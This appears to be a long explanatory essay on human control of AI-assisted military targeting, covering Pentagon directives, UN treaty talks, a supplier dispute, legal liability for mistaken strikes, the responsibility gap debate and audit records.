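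On this reading, what the officer did in that hour easily meets the requirement. Her commander could even do without her approvals if he had made those broader decisions that morning. British policy is similar. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and said this could mean either live supervision or limits set in advance.

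None of these standards includes an error rate, so an army could claim to meet any of them in both the hour with 7 wrong approvals and the hour with 21.

### Control before the last step

Opponents of a binding requirement argue that people can control an attack long before anyone launches it. Engineers decide what the software may treat as a target, testers find out where it fails, and a commander chooses the area, the hours and the rules for opening fire. Soldiers already rely on this kind of control when they fire artillery at places they can't see, since nobody can recall a shell in flight.

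Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, takes a version of this view. He can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but says people must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That confidence would have to come from testing.

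The comparison with a shell is only partly convincing, because somebody has chosen the shell's particular target before the gun crew fires. A commander who tells a network in the morning to attack howitzers across the river has chosen only a type of target, and he can't take account of a family that arrives at noon. The earlier he decides, the more his decision depends on the battlefield staying as he expected.

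Control through design and testing also depends on people doing that work properly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by GAO, the congressional auditor, of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. But four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

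Ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps teach these guidelines, and had filled three by February 2026.

The Pentagon is also shortening some of the early checks. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. They may also grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. This is reasonable for counter-drone weapons, because delay can get soldiers killed. A ten-day limit would be much harder to defend for a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles near farms, because finding out which farm vehicles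 it mistakes for guns could take longer.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A person at the last step can also make things worse. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread good data, and the West Point cadets seem to have rejected about half of the useful corrections from a machine.

A reviewer who can only reject the software's recommendations can't add wrong strikes of her own, though she may reject strikes on real targets. If she can also attack objects that the software has classified as harmless, she can add wrong strikes, as Captain Rogers did.

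Refusing real targets still does harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 recommendations are correct, and the officer wrongly refuses 5% of the correct ones and catches half of the five wrong ones. She gives up nearly five howitzers to prevent two or three wrong strikes. The review is worth having if her commander thinks a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed howitzer, and stops being worthwhile only if he thinks it is less than about twice as bad. Few armies would want to defend the second view in public, but it isn't absurd, because the howitzers she spares may go on to shell a town.

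### Could machines keep the law better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has better information, and it doesn't take revenge. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded legal rules and blocks any that would break them.

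Arkin's comparison is with real soldiers, who often fall short. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The Congressional Research Service quotes another 2018 paper, in which the US government makes the related argument that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

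An ethical governor would probably work best for rules that depend only on reliable facts, such as a ban on firing within 200 metres of a marked hospital. It would be much weaker in the farm example, because if the recognition software reports a howitzer, the governor treats it as a lawful target and lets the attack proceed, even if the report is wrong. A person would also have to specify how much civilian harm is acceptable to destroy a howitzer.

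Several of the advantages Arkin describes don't require the machine to decide alone. A drone pilot in a shelter is also safe from the vehicles on her screen, so she can wait before firing. The fair comparison is between the machine by itself and a person working with the same machine. An army could install the governor and keep the officer, so that either could stop a strike. The army would miss more real targets, but a wrong strike would go ahead only if both failed to stop it.

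Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and no published trial of an engagement network has tested it by comparing soldiers alone, software alone and the two together. For now, it justifies doing that research, but it is weak grounds for removing the officer.

Some opponents would object even if the machine were more accurate, because they believe a human should make the decision to kill a person. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". These opponents also have reason to be uneasy about the forty approvals, because an officer who spends 90 seconds on a label and a score has barely considered the people in or around the vehicle.

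### What Directive 3000.09 demands

American policy relies mainly on control before the last step. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The display must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and the people concerned must be able to audit the technology and its data.

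Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and before troops receive the weapon. Each time, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense must agree. They check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A weapon may need both reviews again if engineers later change its algorithms or commanders want to use it in a substantially different environment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

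The directive is stricter than its vague phrase about human judgment suggests. If officials applied it fully, they shouldn't approve a network for use over Estonian farms when it has been tested only in the Arizona desert. But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It treats minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

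Decision aids usually don't need these senior reviews. The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a program that only produces a list of targets. If the program is part of a weapon system, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the directive's standards for testing and displays, but they don't need senior approval. The table applies the rules to the types of systems discussed so far.

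| System | Status under the directive | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Software that drafts battle plans | Outside it | None |
| Unarmed supply robot | Outside it | None |
| Network in which an officer selects each target | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Drone that homes in on a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Supervised system that shoots down rockets aimed at a manned base | Autonomous, but exempt | None |
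| Drone that finds and attacks trucks along a road by itself | Autonomous | Two |

The officer with forty approvals is in the third row. Her click exempts the network from senior review, whether she catches nine in ten false positives or none. This gives developers an incentive to include an approval button, but much less reason to find out how well people use it. The Pentagon could fix this by requiring senior review for any targeting system that gives operators less than a set time per target, or by making developers measure how many planted errors operators catch.

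Outsiders can't easily judge how the directive works in practice, and official statements don't always help. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the directive has always kept a human operator in the loop, but its text doesn't require one. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Congress has since added some oversight. The Congressional Research Service lists an annual report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required through 2029, and a duty to notify Congress of waivers.

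### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive may soon change. In June, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). There was no public sign of a new version by early December, though an unpublished one could exist. Vincent doesn't mention one in her account of the 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of it before the public does.

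The order suggests some of what the update might contain. It asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A network with a human on the loop could satisfy this definition, and so could one whose supervisor corrects it only after a bad strike. The order doesn't mention approval of individual attacks.

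Other official statements also suggest that a new directive requiring a human in the loop is unlikely. The April 2026 targeting doctrine already anticipates machines that initiate actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but wouldn't directly say whether that would always be true (CBS News, 2026). Just Security argued in July for a smaller change, keeping the existing definitions but updating them.

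### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 2025 drafts from the convention's group of governmental experts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term campaigners prefer. In September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but didn't decide whether it should be legally binding.

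In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to A News. Such a resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate. The convention's review conference in November had the power to start formal treaty negotiations, but only by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could block a decision.

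Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Conference president Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador, said states had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak.

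The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument about how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the conference gave the experts something definite to produce, but the states that opposed negotiations can still refuse to be bound by it.

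Supporters of a treaty mainly fear that the weapons will spread before any rules exist. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. It also doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

States that resist a new treaty make legal and strategic arguments. Russia has long maintained that existing law is adequate, and the United States told other governments in 2018 that automation could help attackers comply with that law. American officials also say they may have to develop such weapons if competitors do. General Dagvin Anderson, who heads US forces in Africa, told CBS News that AI taking over lethal decisions was "ghoulish to me", but he thought it foolish not to adopt the technology because enemies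 will.

Autonomous weapons already fall under the law of armed conflict. That law requires "feasible" precautions but doesn't specify how long an officer must look at a picture or what her screen must show. A treaty could fill this gap, but only if it set specific requirements rather than repeating the existing principles.

Even a strong treaty might not cover the forty approvals. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and each of the officer's approvals could count as intervention. An army could therefore keep its network outside the treaty by keeping her approval step. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define intervention, for example by requiring that the officer have a minimum amount of information or the practical ability to refuse. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control, which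 would likewise require a definition of "meaningfully".

Supporters could instead take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where one country can't block them. Governments also went outside the convention to agree the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which major powers including the United States and Russia didn't join. That treaty led most countries to give up such mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face similar pressure, particularly in countries that expect to fight an army with no such restrictions.

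### When the supplier sets the limits

A company that sells AI to an army can also restrict its use. The best-known attempt led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to change some of its rules, but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

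Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't oppose such weapons in principle. He said they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two positions conflict less over present practice than they appear to.

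On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. The label is meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the government's action while it considered the case.

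The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April order undid the injunction. That may be too simple, since appeals from a California court go to a different appeals court than the one that issued the April order, and the two cases may have covered different parts of the government's action. By late September an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that accompanied C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026). Upholding the blacklisting doesn't establish that the supplier was wrong about reliability.

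The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about relying on a company that might object to a lawful operation, because the elected government, not the company, answers to voters for how it fights. The June order goes further and tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy, unless a waiver of up to a year applies.

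The order combines two kinds of supplier control. A company that could switch off an army's targeting software during a battle would endanger soldiers, and an intruder might learn to do the same. A contract clause that rules out one use in advance carries much less of that risk, because the army knows about it before it builds the system and can buy another model. Anthropic had asked for such a clause. After Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, the Pentagon feared that the company would try to limit other uses too.

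A supplier's refusal also covers only the use it specifies. In May 2026 Claude was still part of the Maven software that American forces used in Morocco. A person approved the target in the three-minute drill there, so Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons didn't apply. It wouldn't apply to the officer with forty approvals either. If Anthropic is worried that the model makes mistakes, requiring an officer's approval only partly addresses that worry when the officer can't catch them.

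The Pentagon can replace a company that refuses to allow a use of its AI, as it began to do with Anthropic, so one supplier can delay a use more easily than prevent it. A law would apply to every supplier and model. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the reliability of the AI models the Pentagon uses. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reports, but both chambers would have to pass them before they took effect.

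## Who is answerable for a wrong attack

When a wrong attack happens despite targeting controls, whether anyone has committed a crime depends mainly on what each person knew and intended.

Suppose a network marks a water company's repair van as a rocket launcher because the pipes on its roof rack look like launch tubes from above. It gives the label a score of 91%. An analyst looks at the item for thirty seconds and approves it. A battery fires, and the shells kill two repairmen and a woman walking past.

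As of May 2025, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025). Lawyers therefore rely on treaties and on cases about ordinary weapons. From these they can work out what a prosecutor would have to prove, but not how judges would apply those rules to software.

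### The analyst

Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* normally requires "intent and knowledge" for a crime. The accused must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause the result or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The analyst meant to hit a rocket launcher, so she probably didn't commit a war crime under this statute, even if she was careless.

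Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake. That test seems stricter than Article 30, since even an unreasonable mistake can be honest. Reasonableness matters more in a court that can convict for recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo. The analyst's own army could also discipline her for simple carelessness.

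Whether she was reckless depends on what she knew about the software. If her superiors told her that 98% of its labels were correct, approving the strike after thirty seconds may have been a defensible risk. The risk was not defensible if she knew that only a third of its flags over farmland were correct, as in the earlier calculation.

The law is less clear about an officer who approves many targets at once. Suppose he approves a list of forty, knowing that about 10% of such targets are wrong, which is the error rate officers reported for Lavender. Each target is probably correct, but the chance that all forty are correct is about 1.5%. A prosecutor could argue that he knew the list would lead to attacks on civilians "in the ordinary course of events". His lawyer could answer that any long artillery campaign is almost certain to hit some civilians by mistake, and that this doesn't make every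 gunner a war criminal.

### The commander

A commander can be guilty of crimes he orders and, through command responsibility, of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. For command responsibility under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, uses narrower wording. The passage quoted by the ICRC requires that superiors knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was breaking the law.

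This may not help the van's victims. Under the 2016 trial judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, a superior answers for a crime "for which his subordinate is criminally responsible". If the analyst made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so her commander can't be held responsible for failing to prevent one. A commander who gives an analyst poor information may therefore make it harder to convict either of them.

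Scharf and Bazzy propose changing how judges apply the law. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate", which the commander must test, monitor and stop when necessary. These duties are sensible, but the software can't commit the underlying crime because, by Scharf and Bazzy's own account, it has no intent. They would also count some developers and procurement officers as commanders, although few such people have effective control over any forces.

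Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. If the drone swarm in Just Security's example broke the law while hunting down the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether command responsibility would apply to the commander who had approved an attack on the formation.

The commander of the van strike would be much more likely to be held legally responsible if he had read three reports that month of the software marking vans as launchers and changed nothing. A court might then judge him for his own recklessness in continuing to use it.

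### The people who supplied the system

If the officers who fielded the network sent it to farmland after testing it only in a desert, Scharf and Bazzy think they could be accessories to a war crime. They compare such officers to Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga hadn't carried out the killings himself, but he had supplied weapons and knew what the attackers were likely to do.

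The comparison with Katanga is weak in the van case because Katanga helped a group with a common criminal purpose, whereas the brigade was trying to hit rocket launchers. It would fit better if the brigade had decided to shell the whole area and used the software's labels as an excuse.

Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) points out that a wrong attack may result from design choices and training data rather than anyone's intent on the battlefield. An engineer may have trained the software on thousands of launchers and very few vans with roof racks. It would be hard to prove that he knew the likely result, especially since, as Scharf and Bazzy note, developers often understand only part of the system they build. The case against him would be much stronger if he had found the fault and left it out of his test report.

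Some scholars would avoid these problems through strict liability, under which a prosecutor does not have to prove fault. Scharf and Bazzy object that its supporters rely on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that still required the crime to be foreseeable. Cambodia's war-crimes tribunal refused to apply that doctrine. Under strict liability, a court could also convict an analyst who had done everything right.

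### The state

International law attributes the acts of soldiers to their state, including acts that exceed their orders. The state can therefore be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and the International Criminal Court's statute does not change this. Several small failures, such as a poor test, an outdated picture and a rushed review, can together put the state in breach.

But a state is liable for a mistaken attack only if it broke a rule, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) connects this duty to the use of AI in choosing targets. If the drone could have watched the van for two more minutes and nobody requested this, the state has probably broken the rule. If the crew checked everything they could and the van still looked like a launcher, the state may not have broken it.

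Victims' families also usually can't sue a foreign army successfully. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that truly autonomous weapons would create such gaps. His example is an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

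1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Otherwise an army treats the people it kills like vermin.
2. A truly autonomous weapon would choose targets for reasons of its own, partly learned from experience.
3. Its programmers can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, just as parents can't for what their grown children do.
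4. The commander can't either, because his orders influence the weapon but don't determine what it does.
5. The machine can't answer for its choices, because that would require punishing it, and it can't suffer.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow allows for occasional accidents. His objection is to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person.

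An analyst who approves an attack could have refused it, so Sparrow's premise that nobody in command controls the choice fails, at least formally. His premise that the machine acts for its own reasons also fails, because the software misread a shape. That error is closer to a shell landing off target than to a decision to kill prisoners, and Sparrow accepts that commanders answer for stray shells.

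He agrees that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but thinks a version of it comes back when people rely crucially on information from AI. He describes a pilot who sees aircraft as icons marked friend or foe and fires because an icon is wrong, which is close to what happened to the Patriot crews. If the analyst had no way to discover that the target was a van, her approval identifies who authorized the attack but does not make it fair to hold anyone responsible.

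### Replies to Sparrow

A common reply is that commanders answer for the risks they accept. Sparrow objects that this would punish them for choices they didn't control. But a commander controls where he uses the software and how much checking he requires, so he can fairly answer for using a desert-tested program over farmland, even if he couldn't have predicted that it would pick this van. This reply works well for today's recognition software, but it would be weaker for a machine that had passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody could have foreseen.

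*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that Sparrow's weapon is incoherent because it supposedly makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow answers by comparing it to a child soldier, who makes real choices but isn't fully responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that future military robots could themselves deserve blame. Neither article helps with the van, since nobody claims that today's recognition software is a moral agent.

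State responsibility can bring compensation and an official explanation, but Sparrow thinks a particular person should accept responsibility for the decision to kill. An army could name a general who agrees in advance to answer for whatever its machines do. Victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible, but the general could be punished for an attack he couldn't have prevented.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the gap in responsibility predates AI. In his example, discussed by Bo, a soldier attacks a vehicle that he genuinely but wrongly believes is an enemy tank. This isn't a war crime, so Heller thinks a gap caused by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Armies' past conduct supports him. In 2015, for example, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its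 members but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that the attack was unintentional.

Bo accepts that the gap in responsibility is old, but she does not think it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can measure whether AI widens it, because armies lack good data on human error and because human and machine errors increasingly cause one another.

Software also repeats its mistakes. If twenty brigades use the same program, twenty analysts could each approve an attack on a wrongly identified van in good faith. Under Heller's comparison, these are twenty honest mistakes. But somebody at headquarters should have noticed the pattern after the first few, and that person's failure to act is harder to excuse.

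### Blaming the person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which someone is blamed for a failure they could do little to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, even though the automatic system had that information.

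Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's program was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

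Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. At Three Mile Island their actions made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored recurring faults and designers had left out the indicator.

She also describes an opposite case. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If the same pattern holds in war, the analyst is most likely to be blamed unfairly in the first days after the strike, when the army knows who approved it but not why the software marked the van.

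Elish studied a handful of accidents that she had selected, so her work doesn't show how often this happens, and it covers public blame rather than legal liability. The analyst has some protection in a war-crimes court, because an honest mistake is a defence. She has less protection from the press and her own army, and could lose her career while the officers who gave her thirty seconds keep theirs.

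### How short is too short?

The treaties don't set a minimum review time, and thirty seconds can be enough. Suppose the analyst needs five seconds to open the picture, ten to compare the vehicle with known launchers and five to check when the drone took the picture. That leaves ten seconds, enough to notice a company logo or a man unloading a ladder. If these were visible and she didn't look, it is fair to blame her.

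If the picture showed only a pale box with tubes on top, she would have needed another camera angle. Getting one might take two minutes, so giving her forty seconds instead of thirty would make no difference. It isn't fair to blame her for approving the attack if a competent person with the same screen couldn't have found the mistake in the time allowed.

An army can test whether an analyst who approved a wrong strike was careless by slipping the same item into the normal work of twenty trained analysts and giving each of them thirty seconds. If seventeen refuse the strike, the original analyst was probably careless, but if seventeen approve it, investigators should look at who designed the screen and set the pace. The twenty shouldn't know it is a test, because people look harder when they expect a mistake.

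The analyst could also have refused because thirty seconds wasn't enough time to check. Blaming her for not refusing is fair only if she could have done so without being punished. Scharf and Bazzy quote an Israeli intelligence officer who described pressure to "bring us more targets". If the analyst's commander demanded 120 decisions an hour, spending two minutes on one van would put her three targets behind.

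A rushed review therefore shifts much of the responsibility to whoever set the pace. The analyst is still partly responsible, particularly if she worked that way for weeks without reporting that she couldn't check the targets.

### Weapons reviews and weekly updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Israel hasn't joined, as Scharf and Bazzy note, and neither has the United States, though it reviews weapons under its own policy.

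Scharf and Bazzy think targeting programs such as the Gospel need these reviews too. That case is easier to make for the network that marked the van, because it sends targets to guns, than for a program that only produces a list. Reviewers also have no agreed error rate at which a weapon fails. Bo asks whether a rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no consensus.

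A review covers a system as it was on a particular date. Suppose lawyers approve version 1 of the network in March and engineers update it every week. By August the brigade is using version 23. One update improved the software's detection of launchers under camouflage nets by giving more weight to tubes. In the earlier farmland example, this might raise the share of harmless objects it flags from 2% to 3%, or from 198 to 297 out of 9,900. If a full review takes ten weeks, one team of lawyers can complete about five a year, while engineers release 52 versions.

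Lawyers could approve limits on what engineers may change without another review, and a test that every version must pass. Running the 9,900 recorded objects through each version would be quick, and 99 extra false flags would be far too many to put down to chance. Banning updates would be a poor solution because an enemy would learn to fool a fixed version and engineers couldn't correct the mistake with roof racks.

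The test would catch mistakes only on objects like those in the recordings. If the recordings include no vans with pipes on the roof, version 23 could pass and still mark the repair van. The army would have to add each confirmed mistake to the test and keep some recordings hidden from the engineers so they couldn't tune the software to pass.

Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who suggests that a serious failure to review a weapon could also make the people involved criminally responsible, if Article 36 imposes duties on individuals as well as states. If the weapon were updated weekly, it would be hard to tell whether the lawyer who approved version 1 or the engineer who released version 23 had failed.

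### The records an inquiry needs

An investigator can't answer most of these questions from a log that shows only the analyst's name and the time of the strike.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The pictures and other data on the analyst's screen, with their ages | Whether she could have seen that it was a van |
| The label, score and threshold | How strongly the software supported a strike, and who chose the cut-off |
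| Time spent, and what she opened | Whether she checked the evidence |
| The length of her queue and any targets she refused | Whether she could realistically refuse |
| The software version and its test results | Whether an update caused the mistake, and who knew about it |
| Earlier reports of similar mistakes | What the commander and developer should have known |

The army would also have to keep a working copy of each version of the software. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. With the old copy, they could run the same drone video through it and see whether it still marked the van.

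Storage space is a weak reason for not keeping the rest. At five megabytes per target, records of 1,500 targets a day would take up about 2.7 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The records would be valuable to an enemy, however, so the army would have to protect them.

Ukraine's Delta keeps these details for each sighting, but an early version of the US Army's new command network reportedly didn't log what users did. The audit requirement in the US directive probably doesn't cover software that only lists targets. Scharf and Bazzy expect investigations to depend on data from inside the AI system, but the army that carried out the attack, or its supplier, will usually hold that data.

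An army could send a sealed copy of its records of each strike to an inspector outside the chain of command the same day. Governments could also agree that if the records are missing, a claims body will presume that nobody properly verified the target. That rule would suit compensation claims against states better than criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt. It would also give armies a reason to keep the records, because losing them would no longer help their case.
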